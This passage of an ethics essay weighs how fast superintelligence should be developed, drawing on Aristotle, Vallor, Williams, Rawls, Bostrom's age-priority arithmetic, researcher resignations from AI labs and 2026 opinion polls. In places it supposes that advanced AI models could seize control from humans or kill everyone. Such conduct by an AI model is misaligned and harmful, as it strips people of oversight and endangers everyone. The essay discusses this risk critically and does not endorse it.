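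Aristotle adds that some acts, such as murder, have no mean because they are wrong in any amount and at any time. If launching a system that might kill everyone is such an act, no speed is virtuous. But surgeons and pilots also risk other people's lives, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why launching the system is closer to murder than to surgery.

Practical wisdom differs from cleverness, which can serve any goal, and it takes experience. Aristotle thought young people could be excellent mathematicians but rarely had practical wisdom, because they had not dealt with enough particular cases. His remark fits the AI industry. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, three of the six members of Jacob Coxon's British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad ended up working for AI labs. The bigger difficulty, though, is that nobody of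 any age has experience with superintelligence.

Aristotle also cites a saying that people should deliberate slowly and then act quickly on what they have decided. A society that followed it might debate superintelligence for years and then launch or stop it within weeks.

### Courage and ambition

On Aristotle's account, brave people fear the right things to the right degree. Someone who fears nothing, not even earthquakes, is closer to mad than brave. A developer who expects a 10% chance of extinction and feels no fear is not showing courage. Timidity is also a vice, and a legislator who bans a technology because it is unfamiliar may be giving in to fear of it while ignoring the diseases it could have cured.

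Courage usually means accepting danger to oneself. A soldier who charges is brave, but a general who orders the charge from a safe distance needs some other virtue to justify the order. Developers who launch dangerous AI risk their own lives along with those of eight billion other people, and courage can justify only the risk to themselves.

Aristotle said that Greek had no name for the right amount of ambition, but he did describe a "great-souled" person, who claims great things and deserves them. A vain person claims more than they deserve. A small-souled person claims less than they deserve, and so holds back from fine projects they could have managed. Aristotle thought smallness of soul was both more common and worse than vanity, a view that people who want to build AI quickly could cite in their favor.

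The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made the best-known case for speed in these terms. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he praises ambition, persistence, bravery and earned pride, and describes technology as an adventure into uncharted territory. He believes a long campaign of pessimism, under names including "existential risk" and "tech ethics", has demoralised society. In his view, people who could have abundance are settling for stagnation. He also calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Few philosophers who distinguish killing from letting die would accept that description when the AI does not yet exist.

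Andreessen also claims humility for his own side. He sees arrogance in experts and officials who plan everyone else's life without suffering the consequences. Coxon made a similar accusation against the AI companies. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes him describing the race to superintelligence as a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's chat system. Unlike Andreessen's experts and officials, a company's leaders would share the consequences of a disaster, but they too would be deciding for everybody.

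If hubris means claiming more than one can do, the builders' own statements count against them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Curing most diseases is a great ambition, but someone who cannot control the system that is supposed to do it might show greater ambition, in Aristotle's sense, by first learning how to control it.

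### Welcoming the unknown

The philosopher James Brusseau defends speed with a different set of attitudes in *Acceleration AI Ethics, the Debate between Innovation and Safety*. He compares two image generators. OpenAI at first limited DALL-E to 400 users so staff could review the pictures and study possible misuse. Stability AI let anyone use Stable Diffusion without giving a name or an email address.

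OpenAI treated uncertainty about the results as a reason to hesitate. In Brusseau's "acceleration ethics", the same uncertainty is encouraging, and people should go ahead because of it, not merely in spite of it. Some travellers similarly buy a one-way ticket in order to change in ways they cannot predict.

Brusseau also holds that innovation is valuable in itself, as art is, before anyone considers its effects on society, so whoever wants to stop a project has to justify stopping it. If a model does harm, the remedy is more innovation. Stability AI, for instance, left its image generator running and offered $200,000 for the best open-source deepfake detector.

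This outlook suits image generators, whose failures people can usually recover from. It is much less suited to a system that might leave nobody alive to invent a remedy. The traveller with the one-way ticket also risks only their own future. Brusseau allows for stopping AI when the reasons outweigh its creative value, and a serious chance of extinction presumably qualifies. He compares acceleration to riding a big wave, and grants that it may have been better not to catch it.

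Brusseau's most Aristotelian idea is that rules should develop through use. He cites an image generator whose makers assigned gender at random to neutral words, so people who asked for sumo wrestlers got women. He would instead let users' corrections gradually shape the results, with ethicists working alongside the engineers. If practical wisdom comes from handling particular cases, those ethicists should acquire more of it than a committee that writes guidelines before anyone has used the system.

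### Learning to judge when everything changes quickly

The philosopher Shannon Vallor also thinks that people become wise through practice, but she argues in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) that rapid technical change interferes with this. People learn good judgement by acting, seeing what follows and adjusting their habits, which works best when the future resembles the past. New technologies now alter social life so quickly, and in such unpredictable combinations, that people struggle to see what a good life will require even a few decades ahead. This makes practical wisdom more necessary and harder to acquire.

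A doctor, for example, learns when to trust a diagnostic program by using it on many patients and finding out what was wrong with them. If finding out takes two years and a new version arrives every six months, the doctor's lessons are always about a program four versions old. And if nobody can see how the program reaches its conclusions, the doctor also cannot tell which lessons still apply.

Vallor proposes cultivating "technomoral virtues", which are largely familiar traits adapted to new technology. Her list of twelve includes honesty, self-control, humility, courage, care and flexibility. She describes courage as a habit of intelligent fear and hope about what technology may bring, and humility includes giving up the faith that new inventions always bring more control. She draws on Confucian and Buddhist ethics as well as Aristotle, partly because a global technology needs virtues that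 people in different cultures can recognise.

Her argument supports slower change better than it supports a ban, since people cannot learn to live well with a technology they never encounter. It applies to adoption as much as to research. A pause in training new models would help the doctor only if hospitals used the time to learn the limits of the models they already had.

### Humility, patience and care

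Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, expressed a related worry when he resigned in February 2026. The Hans India's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Mrinank Sharma Quits, Chooses Poetry Over Tech* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity's wisdom must grow as much as its power to affect the world. Unlike Brusseau, Sharma sees powers that people do not yet understand as a reason to wait.

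Catholic teaching contained a version of this argument before the current AI boom. In his 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis wrote that nobody was proposing a return to the Stone Age, but that people needed to slow down and recover the values that "delusions of grandeur" had swept away. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued a doctrinal note on AI. It treats human inventiveness as a gift from God and repeats John Paul II's question of whether technical progress is making people better, including more responsible and readier to help the weak. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

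John Paul II's question is a useful test of how fast AI should be developed, even for people who do not share his religion, because a society could become more capable every year without getting better at using its capabilities. But the test doesn't always favour delay, since someone readier to help the weak may want to cure them sooner.

Care can also support either speed or delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. It would be unfair to call his wish for faster medicine greedy or vain. Patience is admirable in someone waiting for their own benefit, but less admirable when other people are ill, just as courage is less admirable when it risks other people's lives.

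### What integrity requires

People with integrity live by the convictions they profess, which is an awkward standard for anyone who believes their own work might help to kill everyone. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, though he puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, found current employees' agreement about the danger more shocking than Coxon's resignation. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* more sympathetically describes the situation as a trap, in which people on both sides believe the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone.

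Bernard Williams invented a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A simple count of consequences favours accepting. Williams thought this reasoning was incomplete, because George would have to treat his deepest commitments as one more item to trade off, when they are part of what makes his life his own.

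Coxon acted as Williams might have hoped George would. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that competitive pressure would lead teams to skip steps. He objected to the race itself, so better conduct within it would not have satisfied him.

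The kind of work a researcher leaves also matters. A pretraining researcher's departure removes some of the effort that makes models more powerful, but losing a safety researcher may reduce the effort that makes them less dangerous. Joe Benton continued his safety work after leaving Anthropic by moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026).

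Carlsmith thinks some people should stay at AI companies. He took a job at Anthropic helping to write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but doesn't think his choice depends on this, because a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation. He accepts that employees tend to strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so the good they do has to outweigh that. He also thinks Anthropic might one day need to leave the AI race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

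George's laboratory aimed to develop weapons, while Anthropic says it aims to develop safe AI. It is therefore easier for Carlsmith than for George to do his job without betraying his convictions, but also easier for him to deceive himself, because almost any task at such a company can look like a contribution to safety.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, describes this kind of self-deception from experience in his open letter *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He recalls that, to continue the work he loved, he convinced himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but urges researchers who put safety first to leave.

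Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who were close to resignation, accepting the race as given and trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Aristotle observed that people deliberate only about what they think they can change. Researchers who regard the race as inevitable may therefore stop asking whether they should be in it, even if they think carefully about everything else. Benton makes a practical version of this point, writing that people are choosing to build AI.

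Bengio's advice warrants some caution because his letter is partly a recruitment appeal for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI intended to be safe by design. The effects of the advice would also depend on how many people followed it. If most safety researchers left a company at once, it might be forced to change course, but if only the most worried left, it would have fewer staff willing to object.

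Integrity probably does not require everyone to resign. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low but fears what later systems might become, so he can consistently work on current models and refuse to work on later ones. He and others in his position should still decide in advance what would make them leave, because Bengio's experience suggests that they may not recognise when it is time to go. They also owe the public an honest account of the danger. Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to publish without approval on anything except his own work at Anthropic, and says that losing his public voice would be a strong reason to leave.

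### Whether the companies mean it

Some critics don't believe the companies' calls for restraint are sincere. Kampmark (2026), in *Counterfeit righteousness*, finds it suspicious that Amodei's essay on pacing appeared only days after Coxon's resignation, and sees the old competitive instinct in its warnings about China. Hindustan Times reports that supporters of rapid AI development see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in rules that favour the biggest companies, which can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small rival. Coxon says he made the decision alone and sought advice from the AI safety community afterwards.

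Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators, and that it has tried to put "prudence over profit". He also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whether or not other companies do the same. That promise is better evidence of sincerity than the essay's language, because evaluators might find something embarrassing. But he presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage, so it would demand less of the company than slowing down on its own.

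Coxon's account counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing. He says executives tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private, whereas an advertiser would do the opposite. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. The larger audience does not make Coxon more credible, because a popular post can attract more readers simply by being popular, whether or not its warning is true.

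Motives matter more in virtue ethics than in most other theories. Aristotle distinguishes doing what a just person would do from doing it as a just person does it, which means choosing it for its own sake and from a stable character. A company that slows down to protect its market share has done only the first. But a legislator deciding whether to require slower development can set motives aside, because a good rule remains good even if some of its supporters are selfish.

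### How fast is virtuous?

Critics often complain that virtue ethics does not tell anyone what to do. For example, Andreessen invokes courage to argue for speed, while Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, invokes courage and wisdom to argue for restraint. Both could be sincere, and appealing to courage cannot settle which of them is right.

Aristotle held that educated people expect only as much precision as a subject allows. The consequentialist models look more precise than virtue ethics, but their recommended waits range from nothing to several decades, depending on guesses about safety progress and lifespans. Someone still has to judge those guesses, and that person should be honest about the evidence and not too attached to one answer.

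Virtue ethicists can also be definite about conduct. Hiding an alarming test result is dishonest, and rushing a launch for the glory of being first is vain, whatever the best date turns out to be. But these judgements do not provide a timetable, and a legislator who wants to cap the computing power used in training will have to get the number from somewhere else.

### Character and incentives

A more damaging objection is that circumstances shape conduct more than character does. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who thought they were late. Being on the way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. The philosophers Gilbert Harman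 and John Doris have used results like these to argue that stable virtues are much rarer than people suppose, or do not exist.

AI researchers face stronger pressures than being late for a talk. Benton says competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes Sharma's farewell message, in which he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation.

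Money is the most obvious pressure. A reader challenged Carlsmith for accepting shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he did not want to turn the money down casually, because he also cared about his family, his future freedom and what he could donate. Another Anthropic employee replied that shares hardly affected their own decisions and that friends and colleagues were a far greater source of bias. That may be true, but people are poor judges of what influences them, and bias from friends and colleagues is no reason to accept bias from money as well.

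Defenders of virtue ethics can answer that Aristotle never thought virtue was common, and that one encounter in a doorway reveals little about a person's character. They can also use the experiment to argue for delay. If being in a hurry makes kind people walk past a man who needs help, companies racing to build AI should expect their staff to overlook things they would normally notice.

Good judgement also includes choosing one's circumstances. A researcher who wants to judge AI honestly does well to avoid needing their employer's money, just as an alcoholic who wants to stay sober does well to avoid bars. Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that he could leave Anthropic comfortably even if its shares lost their value.

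Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that practices such as science and medicine have their own standards of excellence, while the institutions that support them compete for money, power and status. Researchers need these institutions but have to resist their corrupting influence. A safety team at an AI company is in this position because the sales that fund its work also create pressure to cut that work short.

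An institution can have something like a virtue if its procedures reliably lead to honest or careful decisions, even when some of its members would prefer otherwise. A company shows something like honesty if safety staff can report bad news without risking their careers and outsiders can check what it publishes. Leaders' good intentions are a weaker protection. The Next Web notes that Anthropic abandoned a voluntary safety commitment in February 2026. Benton wants companies to report serious incidents and near-misses and undergo independent assessment, so that the public does not have to rely on the character of people it cannot observe.

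## Distributive justice

Any launch date an AI company chooses will suit some people better than others, even if the company is honest and careful. The date that gives people the most years of life on average could still shorten children's lives while lengthening those of the old. Theorists of distributive justice ask whose claim is stronger, and who ends up with the money and power that AI creates.

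### Who has least to lose

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for speed. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch fails, and the old and the sick also have less time to wait for the odds of success to improve. A prioritarian gives their interests extra weight, and so should favour an earlier launch than someone who counts every person's years equally would.

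The conflict is easiest to see if AI would add only 20 years to every life. Somebody with 15 years left would have 35 after a successful launch, so launching at a catastrophe probability of p raises their life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 35 > 15, or p < 57%.

For a child with 70 years left, the condition is

(1 − p) × 90 > 70, or p < 22%.

At a risk of 30%, the older person gains 9.5 years on average and the child loses 7.

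If a successful launch gave both of them 1,400 years, the limits would rise to about 99% and 95%, and both would prefer a 30% risk to never launching. They would still disagree about when to launch. Suppose ten more years of safety work would cut the risk from 30% to 10%, and the older person has a 50% chance of surviving those years while the child has a 99% chance. Waiting would then lower the older person's chance of seeing a successful launch from 70% to 45% and raise the child's from 70% to 89%.

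Poverty affects how much risk a person should accept mainly by lowering the quality of the life they stand to lose. Suppose people have 40 years left and a successful AI launch would give them 60 years of excellent life instead. Someone whose current life is 80% as good should accept a risk of death of up to 47%, while someone whose life is only 30% as good should accept up to 80%. Poor people also tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years, but Bostrom finds that it does not eliminate the gap.

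All this assumes that poor people get the same excellent life as everyone else. If the benefits never reached them, they would bear the danger and gain nothing. Bostrom doesn't address how the profits would be divided, which is reasonable in a study of timing, but a prioritarian cannot recommend speeding up AI without knowing this.

### Years left, years lived and whole lives

Let the older person in the 20-year example be 70 and the child 10. The older person is worse off in years left and much better off in years already lived, while their total lifespans without AI, 85 and 80 years, are nearly equal. Now imagine a prioritarian for whom a year gained or lost counts half as much when it belongs to someone with four times as many years. With one person of each kind, the highest risk this prioritarian would accept depends on which years they look at:

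| What makes someone worse off | Weight of the child's year compared with the older person's | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all years count equally) | 1.00 | 32% |
| Fewer years left | 0.46 | 38% |
| Shorter total lifespan | 1.03 | 32% |
| Fewer years already lived | 2.65 | 27% |

At a risk of 30%, only someone who looks at years already lived would refuse to launch.

Bostrom thinks the number of years someone has already lived is the wrong measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years. But in *Fair innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) discuss a case in which one dose would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old,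 and many people would save the 20-year-old. Total lifespan fits both reactions, since without the drug Bostrom's patients would both die at 30, while the others would die at 20 and 70. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* likewise traces the concern about age to a patient's expected age at death, not their present age.

People who agree that the worse off are those with shorter total lifespans can still disagree about which generation that is. Adler and colleagues compare people who face the same chance of surviving each year of life. The older person has already survived years in which the younger one might die, so the older person has a longer expected lifespan and the young get priority. Bostrom expects decades of ordinary medical progress to lengthen the lives of today's young. He suggests that people of about 80 may therefore have the shortest expected lifespans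 in rich countries, which shifts priority towards the old and favours faster AI development. He is unsure which age group has the shortest in poor countries, where many infants die.

A further difficulty is that a failed launch would end the child's life at 10. Adler and colleagues distinguish ex ante prioritarianism, which gives priority according to the lifetimes people can expect, from ex post prioritarianism, which gives priority according to the lifetimes they actually have. If a life four times as long is worth twice as much, the ex ante version accepts a risk of up to 31% in the example. The ex post version accepts only 24%, because it gives so much weight to a death at 10. So for the same two people and the same odds, some forms of prioritarianism favour speed and others favour delay.

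The "fair innings" view favours the young more openly. It holds that everybody should have the chance to reach a normal lifespan and that any years after that are a bonus. The economist Alan Williams, quoted in *One and done?*, thought that dying when one wants to live is always a misfortune, but that it is "not a tragedy to die in old age". Bostrom also considers a stronger "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little for the person living it. On that view, the 70-year-old in the example has nothing left to gain or lose, and the child would reach that age without AI, so only a better quality of life, not extra years, could justify any risk.

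Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because they now come with illness, loneliness and pain, which AI might remove. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence against the full cup view but much weaker evidence against fair innings, whose defenders can agree that an 80-year-old loses a great deal by dying and still think a child has the stronger claim.

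Public bodies disagree about whether to give younger patients priority. *Systemising triage* found that Covid guidelines in Australia and New Zealand favoured patients who had lived through fewer stages of life when clinical prospects were similar, and that Canadian and Pakistani guidelines suggested a similar approach. Belgian and Spanish guidelines rejected the idea, the Spanish ones on the grounds that it violates equal dignity. A common defence of age priority is that everyone who is old was once young, so a lasting rule treats people equally over their whole lives. This defence works less well for superintelligence, which arrives only once, so nobody faces the choice both as a child and as a pensioner. *Healthcare Priorities* distinguishes choosing between two patients from choosing a policy for a whole population. Someone can favour a child over an older patient without wanting national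 policy, or the launch date of superintelligence, to favour children.

### Shared danger, private gains

The case for delay on grounds of justice is that everyone would be exposed to a failed launch, while the profits and the power that comes with controlling the systems might go to a few firms and countries. Amodei fears that the economy will get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", because AI may replace human thinking more broadly and quickly than earlier machines replaced other kinds of work.

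Job losses do more damage when they happen quickly. An occupation that loses 40% of its jobs over 20 years loses 2% of its original jobs each year, and retirement can absorb most of that. If the same loss takes four years, the rate is 10% a year, and most of it has to come from layoffs. Schools, unions and tax authorities also adjust slowly.

The early evidence on jobs was mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations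 to official earnings records. Chatbots had saved their users about 3% of their time but had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Both studies cover systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Among those gaining from AI, Amodei reports that teams of only a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

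Defenders of speed reasonably reply that delay also harms people, many of them poor. If AI's gains go to the wrong people, it may be better to redistribute them than to prevent them. In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI doubles total income but cuts the workers' income to 40, leaving owners with 160. A transfer of 20, an eighth of the owners' new income, would restore the workers' position. Slowing AI would also protect the workers' 60, but the economy would forgo the extra 100 in income.

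Amodei proposes transfers of this sort. For the near term, he suggests wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and training grants. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. He expects fast growth to supply the tax base. Some of these measures would slow job losses without slowing AI research.

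But a government that could make a transfer may not make it. Workers whom employers no longer need cannot threaten to strike, and owners with four times their old income can spend more on politics. So legislators who intend to rely on redistribution have a reason to enact it before the launch, and perhaps to delay the launch until they have. Transfers also cannot compensate people killed by a failed launch. Amodei thinks that people need purpose and agency more than income, and admits that policy cannot supply either directly.

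### What Rawls's principles imply

Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities. They would then accept economic inequality only where it works to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a requirement he called the difference principle.

In the economy just described, rapid AI without transfers is unjust under the difference principle, because workers fall from 60 to 40. A slowdown is also unjust if a transfer of 30 is available, since that would leave workers with 70. The owners would still have 130, but Rawls doesn't count their wealth as an objection in itself. Someone who accepts the principle should therefore want AI soon if its gains reach the poorest, and oppose it if they don't.

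Rawls, however, puts liberty first and does not allow people to trade it for income. If a launch gave one company or government enough power to make elections meaningless, generous payments to everybody else would not make the arrangement just. This is probably the strongest Rawlsian reason to go slowly, because it holds even if income is redistributed.

The difference principle gives weight only to the worst-off group, which many people find too strict. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) describes mixed rules, including one that puts the worst off first until they reach a certain level of welfare and then counts only total welfare. Someone who held this rule might want AI companies to show how their wealth would lift the poorest above a decent minimum, and after that would care only about the total. Others support the opposite mixture. For example, hospitals may treat the sickest first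 in normal times but switch to doing the most good overall in a crisis. People who see the arrival of superintelligence as an emergency might likewise favor doing the most good overall, as consequentialists do.

Rawls covered later generations with a separate just savings principle, under which each generation must pass on enough capital, knowledge and sound institutions for the next one to maintain a just society. People choose the savings rate without knowing which generation they belong to. Once just institutions are secure, generations no longer have a duty to add to this stock, because a just society need not be very rich.

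The principle gives little support to the claim that we owe our descendants faster growth, at least in rich countries. It counts heavily against launches that could leave survivors under permanent tyranny, because such tyranny would destroy the institutions the principle protects. Its bearing on extinction is less clear. The principle governs what people owe to later generations that will exist, and *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who never exist are not wronged by their absence. Many readers will find that argument too hasty. A generation that gambles away the existence of all later ones has hardly done its part in a scheme where every generation passes something on.

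The savings principle also limits how much people must sacrifice for future generations. Later generations live off the savings of earlier ones and cannot repay them. Rawls considered this a natural fact, neither just nor unjust, but he objected to theories that require heavy sacrifices from poorer generations for much richer later ones. A long delay would require today's old and sick to give up the chance of many more years of life so that others could have them more safely, which is a far heavier contribution than ordinary saving. Waiting 170 years, the recommendation from one impersonal model, would surely exceed any fair share.

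Jecker and colleagues draw on the African ethic of *ubuntu* for another approach to duties across generations. *Ubuntu* allows some partiality towards people now living and weighs against sacrificing one member of a community to help many. But it also treats past, present and future people as something like a family, and families sometimes take risks to save a dying grandparent but rarely risk the lives of all their children to do so.

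### Rich and poor countries

Most countries have no company capable of building superintelligence, and their citizens would face its dangers with little claim on the proceeds. One fear is that the first country to build it would stop the rest from following, as the nuclear powers tried to do with non-proliferation treaties. A monopoly on superintelligence could be worse than a monopoly on nuclear weapons, because it would give one country control over most future invention.

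A slowdown could also entrench the leading countries' advantage and deny poorer countries the chance to catch up, depending on what the rule restricts. If the leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 50, a cap at 100 lets the follower catch up while the leader stands still. A rule that lets everyone grow by 10% a year preserves the two-to-one ratio, and after five years the gap has widened from 50 to about 80. A ban on new systems above 50 that exempts existing ones makes the leader's advantage permanent. The entrenchment objection is therefore decisive against some slowdowns and irrelevant to others. Racing offers poor countries no obvious protection either, since they are not going to win the race.

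Poorer countries also have more urgent problems with AI than how fast frontier systems advance. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, generated none. Systems trained on such data may serve Mozambicans badly or not at all. A pause in frontier training would do nothing about this unless governments used it to build networks and adapt existing systems.

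These countries have also had little influence over AI ethics. A 2019 review that Jecker and colleagues describe found 84 sets of AI principles or guidelines, more than a third of them from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America. An international agreement on the pace of AI development would repeat this fault if the same few countries wrote it for everyone else.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

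Jecker and colleagues argue that dramatic warnings about extinction divert attention from harms AI is already causing. They point to invented facts, misinformation, loss of privacy, the replacement of human artists, and biased decisions in medicine, policing and hiring. One preliminary study found that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. They are also suspicious of the technology companies that lead the ethical debate, because these companies have a financial interest in where it goes.

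Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* survey of 1,600 scientists that supports part of this. Of the respondents, 69% worried that AI tools would encourage reliance on patterns without understanding, and 58% that they would entrench bias. Most of the concerns respondents reported were immediate or near-term. But a survey of scientists' worries cannot show that one worry displaces another, and Jecker and colleagues do not test that claim directly. Some displacement is plausible because attention is limited, but concern about extinction could equally bring money and officials into a field that then also examines bias.

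The argument also supports delay less than one might expect. Jecker and colleagues warn that slowing AI could deprive people of its benefits, citing two antibiotics that AI helped to find, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023. They want people to take extinction seriously alongside other concerns, and to respond to it in proportion to dangers such as nuclear war and drug-resistant disease. Their priorities differ from those of people who want to pause frontier training. A hospital program that misdiagnoses Black patients harms them at today's level of capability, so the remedy is to test or withdraw it, whether or not training of the next model is paused.

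### Who decides the pace

A company that found a launch date fair to old and young, rich and poor might still have no right to impose it on everybody else. The decision must also be made fairly, which requires that the people affected have some influence over it and that those who lose can see they were given a hearing. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. He told the Associated Press that AI would simply evolve: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

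Theusch was commenting on a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought development was too slow. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. People can evidently worry about distant and present dangers at the same time. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

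These answers justify less than campaigners sometimes suggest. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) states that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", but the published finding is that they think it is developing too fast. A person can think AI is developing too fast and still reject every available way of slowing it, especially if slowing it would delay cures or give China the lead. About half of the respondents said innovation was a highly important aim for the government, and slightly fewer said the same of competition with China.

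Bostrom's analysis predicts that the old, the sick and the poor should favour faster AI development more than others do. The American figures lean that way on age, though most older people still thought AI was moving too fast (60% of those aged 60 and over, compared with 70% of those under 30). In Russia, older people were more worried than younger ones. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a November online poll of 1,800 adults in which 68% of those over 60 called fears of losing control of AI justified, against 49% of those under 30. The two polls asked different questions, so they are not strictly comparable. Income doesn't fit the prediction well either. Aktuálně.cz's *Skoro třetina lidí očekává, že se AI obrátí proti lidstvu* describes a Czech survey of 512 people in which optimists about AI were more often men, residents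 of Prague and people in higher-income households.

Bostrom anticipated such mismatches. People may disagree about how dangerous AI is, misjudge their own interests, or care about others more than themselves. Häggström, who is 58 and would lose out earlier than most from a long delay, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Overriding views like his in the name of the old and the poor would be the kind of paternalism he rejects.

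Polls of Americans also leave out most of the people with a stake, since Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Children, who in the earlier example have the most to lose from an early launch, cannot vote anywhere. People who will die within a year or two may not live to vote on the matter. A fair process, which nobody has yet built, would need to represent each of these groups, for example through guardians for the young and an international body for countries without AI companies.

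Distrust also makes ordinary politics harder. In the American poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A majority thinks AI is moving too fast, but many of them doubt the politicians who would have to slow it.

Some people inside the industry and Congress have asked for more people to have a say in the decision. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to change course. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him alongside Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress from Arizona, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Wang's concern is who governs after superintelligence arrives. That could go wrong after a slow launch as easily as after a fast one, but a fast launch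 leaves less time to settle the question by vote. A fair vote could also favor an early launch. If well-informed majorities across the world chose one, supporters of delay could still argue that the choice was reckless or violated the minority's rights, but not that a few companies had made it for everyone.

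## The ethics of imposing risk on others

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives, and the bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship. The driver asks your permission to jump the gap. Doing so would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse.

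Häggström wrote this in August 2025, just before OpenAI released its model GPT-5, and he compares the driver to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Like the driver, Altman had a benign aim, to give millions of customers a useful product, and had to weigh it against a possible disaster, a model that might seize control from humans or even kill everyone. Häggström lists three differences. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. Much more is at stake with AI, for good and ill. Unlike the driver, Altman asked few if any of the people he might be endangering, who number eight billion. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

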